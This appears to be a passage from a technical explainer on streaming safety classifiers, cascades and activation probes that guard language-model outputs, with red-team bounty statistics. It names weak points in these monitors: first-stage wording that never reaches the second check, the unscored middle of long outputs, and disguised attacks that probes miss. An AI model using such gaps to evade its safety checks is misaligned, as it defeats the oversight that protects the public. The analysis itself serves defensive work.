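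The software that acts on a flag can also fail. In the red-teaming of Sharma and colleagues' 2025 prototype, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which is about two and a half seconds of text at the speed assumed above. Because of this error, one report looked like a universal jailbreak.

A buffer also allows a milder response than ending the answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests a system that holds 40 tokens, deletes them if the guard flags them, and has the model try again, up to five times. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. With this design, a false alarm may cause only a short pause.

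### A false alarm budget for each check

Every check is another chance to stop a harmless answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual way of scoring streaming guards, in which an answer counts as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. The compounding formula used earlier for sessions therefore applies within a single answer. If an operator will accept false alarms on 0.05% of harmless answers, and each answer gets 500 independent checks, the false alarm rate per check, q, has to satisfy:

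1 − (1 − q)^500 = 0.0005

To keep false alarms to 0.05% of harmless 500-token answers, an operator who checks after every token can allow a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1 million per check. With 20 checks per answer, the limit would be about 1 in 40,000. An operator who mistakenly applied the 0.05% limit to each token's check would stop about 22% of harmless 500-token answers, assuming errors are independent.

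In practice the checks are far from independent, because each one scores the same text as the previous check plus one token. If the scores within each stretch of 25 tokens rose and fell together, 500 checks would act like 20, and a false alarm rate of 1 in 40,000 per check would be enough. As with sessions, the stricter rate of 1 in 1 million is safe however the errors cluster.

An operator can set the threshold without estimating the correlation between scores within an answer. During a shadow deployment, they can record the highest score that each harmless answer reaches and choose the threshold that only 0.05% of those answers exceed. That rate holds only for answers of similar length. If users start asking for answers ten times as long, the share of harmless answers flagged could rise up to tenfold with no change to the classifier.

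Correlated errors also weaken a common safeguard against stray high scores. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe. Suppose one harmless token in 1,000 is wrongly classified as unsafe. If the errors were independent, two in a row would occur in about 0.05% of harmless 500-token answers. If each error instead had a 50% chance of being followed by another, the share would be about 12%. With the same correlation but no two-token rule, about 22% of these answers would be flagged. The rule would therefore cut false alarms by roughly half, whereas it would cut them by a factor of hundreds if errors were independent.

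A budget of this size is achievable. The final system from Cunningham and colleagues scored answers continuously and flagged only 0.05% of live queries, although a second classifier helped decide the suspicious cases.

### Labels that apply only to the whole exchange

A streaming classifier has to score every partial answer, but its training examples usually carry a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two training answers share a 200-token opening about how laboratories grow viruses. One then describes the history of vaccines, and the other gives instructions for making a virus more dangerous. The opening is harmless, but it appears in one example labeled "harmless" and in another labeled "harmful".

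The 2025 output classifier from Sharma and colleagues learned to predict, after each token, whether the full answer would be harmful. Let y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let p_t be the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. The training procedure minimised this loss:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over t of BCE(y, p_t)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log(p_t) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. The next-token loss, the ordinary penalty for predicting text badly, acts as a stabiliser with weight λ.

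This loss is smallest for the shared opening when the classifier predicts 0.5 throughout. That prediction matches the training data, where half of such openings lead to harm. In live traffic almost none do, so a low threshold would block many harmless answers before they contained anything of concern.

The system can't retract a decision to stop, so the researchers used the cumulative maximum, which replaces p_t with the highest probability so far. If a harmless answer gets one high score early on, the classifier is then penalized at every later token as well. But only the highest-scoring token is used to correct the model, which can make training unstable. They therefore started with the ordinary predictions and shifted gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

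### Anthropic's 2026 solution

Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss so that the classifier could score a harmless opening as harmless even when the answer later turned harmful. They applied the method to their activation probe, which produces a score z_t at each token. The score can be any number, and the sigmoid function, σ, converts it into a probability, so −4 becomes 1.8%, 0 becomes 50% and +4 becomes 98.2%.

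The first step is to average the latest 16 scores:

average_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Averaging scores over a window of the last 16 tokens prevents one stray token from stopping an answer. If 15 scores are −4 and one is +10, the average rises only to about −3.1. Training skips the positions before the 16th token, which have no full window, unless the whole exchange is shorter than 16 tokens.

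The second step gives each position its own weight in the loss:

loss = sum over t of w_t × BCE(y, σ(average_t))

w_t = exp(average_t / τ) / (sum of exp(average_s / τ) over all positions s)

The weights add up to 1, and positions with high scores get most of the weight. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weight is. A very small τ puts nearly all of it on the highest score, and a very large τ spreads it almost evenly across all positions. The researchers used τ = 1.

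Suppose an exchange has 500 scored positions, and the averaged score is −4 at 484 of them and +4 at the other 16. Those 16 are about 3% of the positions but receive 99% of the weight. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average over all positions.

| True label | Weighted loss | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.06 | 3.89 |
| Harmless | 3.98 | 0.15 |

If the exchange is harmful, a classifier whose score peaks briefly at the harmful passage has made no real mistake. Weighting all positions equally would penalise it heavily for calling the other 484 positions harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the same peak would have blocked the answer. Equal weighting would almost ignore that error, while the new loss concentrates on it. The researchers chose not to weight positions by the score's absolute value, because that would also have penalised confident harmless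 scores on harmless openings.

In deployment, a running average replaces the 16-token window:

new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × latest score

Here, a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the average responds. The system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers didn't try the running average during training because the window already worked well and was easy to implement.

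Smoothing delays detection slightly. If the raw score jumps from −4 to +4 when harm begins, a 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach zero. At 50 tokens a second, that is 0.16 seconds, which a short buffer could hide.

The team trained versions of the probe without smoothing, without weighting, and without either, then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. They set each version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The version with neither change let through the most attacks. Either change alone reduced the number, and the full probe, which used both, let through the fewest, about 1.4%. A window of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

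The same team also found that the weighted loss outperformed both 2025 methods, the cumulative maximum and the gradual blend. Because every version had the same refusal rate, the gain didn't come from blocking more harmless conversations. But the tests counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after most of the harmful text had appeared. They therefore show that the method catches more attacks, but not whether it catches them sooner.

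### Three other ways to train a streaming guard

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and answers, 44% of them harmful, with labels for the parts of each answer. A language model labelled each sentence, and the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful. This rule is crude because an innocent noun in a harmful sentence gets the same label as the dangerous one. The researchers chose it after two more direct ways of finding harmful words gave unreasonable results.

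The Streaming Content Monitor was trained on the dataset and stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens as harmful. During training, it also classifies the complete answer, and an extra penalty applies if that classification is inconsistent with its token scores. On average, it stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens, and it caught more than 80% of harmful answers within the first 30% of their tokens.

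The Qwen team looked for the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. For each partial answer, several language models wrote possible continuations, and a guard judged the results. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, another model judged only the text written so far. This second test was necessary because some models produce harmful continuations from almost any opening. The team labelled tokens as safe up to the first one that met both conditions, and as unsafe from that token on.

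According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored only about two points lower than the version that reads complete answers. In 86% of the test answers, it first flagged a problem within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. Detection was slower when the text included the model's private reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. The streaming version found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

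StreamGuard, from Kavumba and colleagues, forecasts harm instead of looking for a boundary. Four language models each wrote four continuations of a partial answer, and a guard scored all 16. The average score became the training target. An answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high target because most continuations would contain them. An answer that begins with "The" gets a low target, even if that answer later turns harmful.

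The table gives results for the largest version of each guard. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with 100 as the maximum.

| Guard | F1 | False positive rate | When it stops harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | 97.5 on FineHarm | 2.3% on FineHarm | After 18% of the text, on average |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 80.4 on six benchmarks | 4.6% on XSTest answers | By the end of the first unsafe sentence in 89.9% of cases |
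| StreamGuard | 81.9 on six benchmarks | 4.5% on XSTest answers | By the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases |

The Streaming Content Monitor was trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, while the other two guards were tested on six benchmarks with different policies, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the better guard.

A forecast of how an answer will end depends on which models write the continuations. If those models comply more readily than the guarded model, the forecast will overestimate the risk of harm, and the guard will stop answers that would have ended in a refusal. Reviewers cannot identify these errors in live use because a stopped answer has no ending to judge. An operator can measure them only by letting some answers finish, as in a shadow deployment.

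### Whether earlier stops cost more false alarms

A standard safety classifier can raise many false alarms when it checks partial text. Li and colleagues trained such classifiers on complete answers and then ran them on partial answers as they grew longer. The false positive rates below are 100% minus the share of harmless answers that each system passed.

| Model size | Complete answers | Same classifier on partial answers | Streaming Content Monitor |
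|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

Training on partial text removed nearly all of the extra false alarms, so a guard trained this way can stop answers early without stopping many more harmless ones. For any given guard, though, stopping earlier still produces more false alarms. Requiring the Streaming Content Monitor to detect more harmful tokens before stopping an answer raised precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. Given FineHarm's mix of answers, these figures imply that the false positive rate fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%.

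StreamGuard shows the same trade-off. When Kavumba and colleagues trained it on the worst continuation instead of the average, on-time stops rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, and false positives on XSTest rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. It caught about nine more of 813 harmful answers and wrongly stopped about eight more of 368 harmless ones. This would be a bad trade where harm is rare, though it may look fair on a test set. If one answer in 1 million is harmful and a catch is worth 2,000 false alarms, the harm from a 2.3-point rise in false positives would outweigh the benefit even if recall went from zero to 100%.

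The largest StreamGuard stopped more harmful answers on time than Qwen3Guard, at almost the same false positive rate. But the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard wrongly flagged 6.0% of the harmless answers, against 4.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. That is a difference of about four answers out of 368, too few to show that either guard raises fewer false alarms.

A guard can also stop an answer early because it is judging the request instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair were to the same prompt, but only one turned harmful partway through. The first version of their guard stopped the harmful answer and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. It stopped both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never stopped only the safe one. On the harmful answers, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began.

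The cause was the training data, in which about 98% of harmful answers were harmful from the first token. The guard could therefore do well using the prompt alone. In an early attempt, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe, which halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points. They then trained on matched pairs, many of which had a safe opening before the harm, and averaged the new model's weights with the old one's. False positives on six benchmarks fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912, and overall accuracy improved. Averaging lost some of the improvement in catching harm that begins midway through an answer, so an operator who cares most about that might choose a different mix of the two models' weights.

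The same shortcut may affect other guards. In FineHarm, a rule that stopped every answer to a harmful prompt would catch 99% of harmful answers and wrongly stop 37% of harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter classifier caught 98% and wrongly stopped 37% when it ran on partial answers. This similarity could be a coincidence, since the smaller classifiers had much lower false positive rates. The Streaming Content Monitor wrongly stopped only 2.3% of harmless answers, so it was not relying on the prompt alone.

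Users lose much of the benefit of checking the answer if the guard judges the prompt instead. *FreoStream* (2026) distinguishes over-refusal by a model from over-refusal by its guard, in which the guard blocks a safe and helpful answer that the model was willing to give. If a vaccine researcher asked a question that sounds dangerous, a guard that judges the prompt would block the answer even if the model had limited it to safe material.

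### Whether the test sets resemble real traffic

The main timing test can't measure false alarms because all 813 of its answers, which the Qwen team collected and Kavumba and colleagues reused, are unsafe. A guard that stopped every answer at its first word would score 100% for timeliness. In 91% of the answers the first sentence is already unsafe, so the test contains few that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, which are the difficult cases for a streaming guard.

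Harmful answers make up 17% to 57% of each of the six benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues used. At a single threshold, their final guard's false positive rate was zero on HarmBench, 4.9% on WildGuardTest, 27% on Aegis 2.0 and 14.3% overall. The result therefore depends much more on the choice of test set than on which of the leading guards is used.

Some of those errors were caused by the tests themselves. The developers reviewed 3,107 errors by an earlier version of the guard and judged that only about two-thirds were genuine. Most of the others came from test labels that were wrong or followed a different policy. If only two-thirds of the final guard's false positives were genuine, its overall false positive rate would fall from 14.3% to about 9.5%, which is still 190 times the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's system on live traffic.

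These benchmarks, like the over-refusal test sets, are harder than ordinary traffic, so that gap doesn't mean the open guards are 190 times worse. The open guards also cover many kinds of harm, in some cases including insults and privacy violations, while Anthropic's system covered only weapons. An operator would still need to test one of these guards on their own traffic before using it to block answers.

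### Long agent runs

AI agents that work for hours produce far more text than a chatbot in one answer. Suppose an agent writes 500,000 tokens in an eight-hour job. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1 million per token, which was low enough for a short answer, would stop 39% of harmless runs if errors were independent. To stop no more than 1% of them, the rate would have to be about 1 in 50 million.

The time lost to each stop also depends on how much work the agent has to redo. If stops come at random moments and each one sends the agent back to the beginning, the eight-hour job would take about 10.4 hours on average at the 1-in-1-million rate. Saving progress every half hour would reduce the average loss from about 2.4 hours to eight minutes. That estimate is too optimistic because errors are correlated. An agent repairing a security flaw may trigger the same false alarm each time it reaches the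 same step, and saved progress won't get it past that step.

Rules designed for short answers can also behave differently in long runs. The Streaming Content Monitor counts the tokens it flags as harmful from the start of the answer. If it wrongly flagged one harmless token in 100,000 and stopped the answer at the fifth flag, it would almost never stop a harmless 500-token answer, but it would stop more than half of harmless 500,000-token runs. An operator could avoid this by counting only recent tokens. Long outputs can cause a monitor to miss harmful content too. Lenin and colleagues trained their guard on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, it scores one window at the start and one at the end, which would leave the middle unchecked in outputs of more than about 4,000 tokens.

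Agents have less need for token-by-token checks, because often nobody is reading the text as it appears. The system can hold a complete step and check it before running the command or delivering the file. A run of 500 steps would then need 500 checks instead of 500,000, and a false alarm rate of 1 in 50,000 per step would keep false stops to 1% of runs. Each check would also cover a finished step instead of a fragment. A 1,000-token step takes 20 seconds to write at the assumed speed, so a one-second check would add only 5%. But the guard would have to classify commands as well as prose, and Lenin and colleagues leave the scoring of tool calls to future work.

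## Screening in stages to cut cost and false alarms

A classifier that blocks answers must be accurate enough to let harmless ones through and use little enough compute to run on every exchange. Few models meet both requirements, so several companies use a cascade. The first stage uses little compute, reads all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a second stage, which is more accurate but needs more compute. The second stage decides whether to block. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute, but the user gets the answer as usual if the second stage clears it. The first stage can therefore use a very low threshold and flag far more harmless exchanges than a blocking classifier could.

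### Cost, false alarms and recall

Let c1 and c2 be the costs of running the two stages on one exchange, and let e be the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The average cost per exchange is:

cost = c1 + e × c2

The system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so the rates multiply. With f1 for the first stage's false positive rate and r1 for its recall:

overall false positive rate = f1 × (second stage's false positive rate on the harmless exchanges it receives)

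overall recall = r1 × (second stage's recall on the harmful exchanges it receives)

Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and 98% of harmful ones, and the second stage flags 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives and 97% of the harmful ones. The overall false positive rate is 0.05% and recall is 95%, the same as in the billion-exchange example. The first stage would escalate about 50 million exchanges a day, and the second would block about 500,000 of them. If the first stage blocked exchanges instead of escalating them, 50 million harmless requests a day would go unanswered.

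If the first stage costs a hundredth as much as the second and escalates 5% of traffic, the cascade costs 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 times as much as running the second stage on everything, a reduction by a factor of about 17. A free first stage would increase that factor only to 20, because 5% of traffic would still need the second stage. To save more than that, the operator would have to escalate less traffic by raising the first threshold, which would miss more harm.

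Overall recall can't exceed the first stage's recall. In the example, 20 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges each day never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second stage would miss them.

That ceiling can be much lower than a detector's headline score suggests. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors for AI agents that combine observable signals with activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. On two benchmarks, the monitors had areas under the ROC curve of 0.957 and 0.935, where 1 is perfect, but they detected only 64% and 72% of cases when thresholds were set for 5% false alarms. If they were the first stage of a cascade at those thresholds, 28–36% of cases would never reach the second stage. The benchmarks did not cover weapons, so a weapons classifier could do better or worse.

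A threshold's false alarm rate can also change after launch. On another benchmark in the same paper, thresholds meant to produce 10% false alarms produced 19–20%. In a first stage, that would nearly double the number of exchanges sent to the expensive check.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

A second stage usually makes mistakes more often on escalated exchanges than on ordinary ones, because whatever triggered the first stage may also trigger the second. Suppose the second stage would wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless exchanges if it read all of them, and the first stage escalates 5%. The combined false alarm rate then depends on how much the two stages' mistakes overlap.

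| Overlap between the two stages' false alarms | Second stage's false positive rate on escalated exchanges | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Partial | 1% | 0.05% |
| Complete | 4% | 0.2% |

With independent errors, the cascade cuts false alarms by a factor of 20. With complete overlap it cuts none, although it still saves computation.

Overlap between the two stages' misses, by contrast, raises recall, because the first stage does no harm by missing an exchange that the second would have missed anyway. With recalls of 98% and 97%, the cascade catches 95% of harmful exchanges if the misses are independent, but 97% if the second stage would also miss everything the first misses. An operator therefore wants two stages that raise different false alarms but miss the same harmful exchanges.

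An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a cascade sometimes performed slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. The researchers think that a first stage with a low enough threshold prevents many of the false alarms the strongest classifier would raise, while losing few of its correct detections.

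They also warn that this advantage might not hold against attackers. If an attacker finds wording that the weak first stage classifies as safe, the strong second stage never checks it. A slightly lower first-stage recall on ordinary test data could therefore become a serious weakness once people search for such wording. The study didn't test this, because its attack data came from people who had targeted other systems.

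### From paired classifiers to a cascade

Anthropic says its 2025 pair of classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. The exchange classifier that replaced the pair cost one and a half times as much because it used a larger model to check answers.

Cunningham and colleagues then built a two-stage cascade. They trained the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first from an internal model about one-third as large and costly. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Taking the second stage's cost as 1, the formula gives:

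cost = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that 0.433, or 77%, which matches the share in the paper.

The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but only part of the saving comes from screening in stages. By the formula, staging makes the system 2.3 times cheaper than running the new second stage on everything (1/0.433). Newer models and more efficient software account for the rest, which should be another factor of about 2.3. The paper gives a threefold saving for the updated second stage alone, which would imply a total factor of 6.9 (3 × 2.3) rather than 5.4. The threefold figure may be rounded or may come from a different comparison.

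The first stage accounts for 77% of the cost, so escalating fewer exchanges could not save much more. Escalating none would lower the cost only from 0.433 to 0.333. A first stage that cost almost nothing and still escalated 10% of exchanges would lower it to 0.10.

### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text through a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of activations, which the model needs anyway to choose its next word. An activation probe reuses these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

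z = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + b

The x values are activations, the w values are weights and b is a constant. Training uses the streaming loss described earlier to adjust the weights and the constant so that z is high for harmful exchanges and low for harmless ones. The main model doesn't change.

The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many, because it has to process the text from scratch.

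Counting operations leaves out the work of moving activations inside a server, but other evidence suggests that this work can be small too. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 activation-based classifiers at once and kept 97–98% of the server's normal throughput. Their classifiers apply a few logic gates to yes-or-no features extracted from the activations. The classifiers averaged about 80% accuracy across 24 tasks, which is too low for blocking answers.

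Anthropic's linear probe, which Cunningham and colleagues trained on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, was much stronger. In the red-team tests described earlier, with every classifier set to the same refusal rate, the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller external classifier and almost as many as the one built from Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. Using more than about a quarter of the training data did not improve the results.

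A probe can do this with little computation because the main model has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text. In the 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computation as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier worked better, roughly matching a separate classifier that used 25% as much. The retrained layer uses more computation than a probe but far less than the separate classifier it matched.

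### Why a probe and a classifier make different errors

An external classifier uses its own, usually smaller, model to process the text of an exchange, while a probe uses the main model's internal activations. The two may therefore respond to different features of the same exchange, even if they were trained on the same examples.

To test this, Cunningham and colleagues compared how different systems ranked the same attacks. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed with each other less than the two external classifiers did. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than using either alone, while averaging the two external classifiers' scores helped only modestly. The researchers chose the best weights for these averages using the test data, which can make results look better than they are, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the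 Haiku classifier.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because changing a model's internal state is harder than changing its wording. That is plausible, but the comparison used attacks developed against other defences. An attacker who could repeatedly test a probe might find weaknesses that those attacks did not exploit.

The researchers do not say how large the probe's excess of false alarms on harmless science was. When the probe is only a first stage, these false alarms mostly add computation, because the second stage can clear the exchange. If the probe blocked answers on its own, chemists and biologists would have harmless questions refused.

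A probe can raise fewer false alarms than a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Google DeepMind's tests, the selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, while the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%. False alarm rates may depend on the subject and training data as much as on the type of classifier.

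### The final Anthropic system

In Anthropic's final design, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are raw scores, where 0 corresponds to 50%. Suppose the probe gives a chemistry question +2. If the classifier is confident that the question is harmless and gives it −4, the final score is −0.7, or about 33%. If the classifier is only slightly confident and gives it −1, the final score is +0.65, or about 66%. The second stage can overrule the probe only if it is fairly confident, so some of the probe's tendency to score harmless science too high may carry over into the final decision.

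During the month of shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system would have blocked only about 1 in 110 escalated exchanges. At a billion exchanges a day, these rates would mean 55 million second checks and 500,000 blocks.

The published costs fit the formula. The table sets the cost of the rebuilt 2025 system at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
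|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

If the two-stage cascade's total cost of 27.8 is 0.433 times the cost of running its second stage on all traffic, that second stage alone would cost about 64. Running a similar classifier on 5.5% of traffic would cost about 3.5, which matches the published figure for the final system. The probe therefore adds almost nothing to the cost, nearly all of which comes from escalated exchanges. The exchange classifier costs about 43 times as much as the final system, and the two-stage cascade about 8 times as much.

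The paper also reports a 100-fold saving over running the Haiku classifier on every exchange, but that result comes from a test set and would require escalating about 1% of exchanges. At the 5.5% escalated on live traffic, the saving is about 18-fold, which is a better guide for operators planning a similar system.

Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4.0 with the final system would take about 1% as much computation as running the main model itself. The percentage would be higher for a main model that uses less computation per answer, because the second-stage classifier would still use the same amount.

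### What the red-team results can support

The red-teamers tried to find a single method of getting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The maximum bounty was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

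Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the final system. That is about 114 attempts an hour, so software probably made many of them. The red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and none that got the system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail.

The final system has the lowest rate in the table, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence that it is safer than the two-stage cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding one is unsurprising. Even at the rate for the original pair of classifiers, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. There is stronger evidence that the three newer systems, taken together, are safer than the original pair, because they had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts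 and the original pair's rate would have produced about 19.

The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and paid more for methods that worked on many questions. These changes probably helped attackers and so would make the later systems look worse. But the systems guarded different Claude models, some of which may have been better at refusing on their own.

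The universal jailbreaks that experts found outside the bounty programme were for the two-stage cascade without the probe. More than half a million bounty attempts had failed to find one. The clean result for the final system may therefore reflect who was attacking as much as how good the defence was. It still supports the narrower conclusion that replacing most of the compute-heavy checks with a probe did not make the system noticeably easier for bounty hunters to break.

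### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

The first stage of OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor checks only whether content is about biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for danger and so can clear most biology homework without a second check.

A topic filter has an easier task, and its mistakes may be largely unrelated to those of the second stage. The filter might flag a history essay that mentions plague, but a reasoning model should clear it because it contains no laboratory instructions. However, every ordinary biology question also goes to the expensive second stage, so the escalation rate can't fall much below biology's share of traffic.

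OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives these results for the two stages:

| Stage | What it has to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Biology-related content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous dual-use or weapons content | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI tested the filter on a mix of exchanges meant to represent live traffic and set its threshold for a recall of at least 95%. If 3% of live exchanges concerned biology, the filter would escalate about 3.9% of all traffic, and about a quarter of the escalated exchanges would not concern biology. If the reasoning monitor cost as much as writing the answer, running it on the escalated exchanges would add about 3.9% to the total cost, plus the cost of the filter.

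The product of the two recalls, 80%, is not a reliable estimate of the system's overall recall. The filter's 96% recall is for all biology, including homework, but the calculation requires the share of dangerous exchanges that the filter passes to the second stage. That share could be higher than 96%, because detailed laboratory instructions are usually easy to recognise as biology, or lower, because attackers may disguise the subject. The second stage's recall was also measured on a deliberately difficult test set.

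The monitor did much better on a different set of attacks. The GPT-5 system card describes an outside campaign with 28,367 attempts and 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were harmless answers that had been graded incorrectly. Zero misses in 58 would normally suggest a miss rate below about 5%, but the examples came from only six groups of similar attacks, so the real uncertainty is larger. Another team, FAR.AI, spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 and found a possible way past the monitors, but that method substantially reduced the quality of the answers.

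OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT Agent and did not retest them. In March 2026, OpenAI still referred readers to the GPT-5 card for the biology safeguards on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The published recall figures date from July 2025, so they may not reflect how the monitors perform on traffic to later models.

Some newer checks cover much more traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself and runs whenever Astra uses tools outside the company. OpenAI says this comes at "significant compute cost". A topic filter would be less useful here because an agent can take an unauthorised action during almost any task.

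### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read only the request, so the results don't show how well the probes would detect harmful answers. The main difficulty was long inputs, because a user can give Gemini an entire codebase and a harmful request may take up only a few lines of it.

A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can lose that signal, while one that uses the highest score can raise a false alarm because of a single harmless token. The probe the researchers selected takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest average. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

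| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | False alarms on short ordinary prompts | Newly disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.05% | 47.6% |
| Probe using highest scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 44.8% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 20.7% |

The researchers trained the selected probe only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked well but cost 22 times as much.

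They chose thresholds by weighting the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates rather than individual exchanges, one miss would still count as much as 100,000 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 1 million. An operator who considered a catch worth only 2,000 false alarms would need to weight the false positive rate 500 times as heavily as the miss rate.

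Google's cascade uses two thresholds. It accepts the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high and asks a language model only about scores in between. The overall false positive rate is therefore:

share of harmless exchanges above the upper threshold + share in the middle × second stage's false positive rate there

Skipping the second check for high scores saves computation, but it means that some harmless users' outputs are never rechecked. A better language model in the second stage won't help a security tester whose normal work regularly produces very high scores.

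Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, this implies sending about 2% of prompts to Flash. Sending 8% reduced the error further. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than Flash at every cost level. The error bars are wide, however. The researchers also tried many thresholds on the test data to get these results, so gains on new traffic are likely to be somewhat smaller.

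Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. At that scale, the test results would not justify blocking on the selected probe's score alone. A false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts would produce 7 million false alarms in a billion harmless exchanges, 14 times as many as a rate of 0.05% would.

Disguised attacks are also a problem for the cascade. At its chosen threshold, the selected probe caught only 57.5% of the newly disguised attacks. If the cascade escalated only prompts above that threshold, it could catch no more than 57.5% of these attacks, even with a perfect second stage. A lower threshold would send more of them to the language model but require more second checks. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

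## Deciding what happens to a flagged exchange

When a classifier flags an exchange, the operator can do anything from quietly logging it to calling the police. A mistaken log entry has almost no effect on the user, but a mistaken police report can do lasting damage, so calling the police requires much higher precision than logging.

The rule for choosing a threshold works here too. Let C be the harm a response does to a harmless user, and B the harm it prevents when the exchange really is harmful. The response is worth using when:

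precision > C / (C + B)

The table below uses invented values. A refusal counts as 1, and stopping a harmful exchange is worth 2,000 refusals, as in the earlier threshold example.

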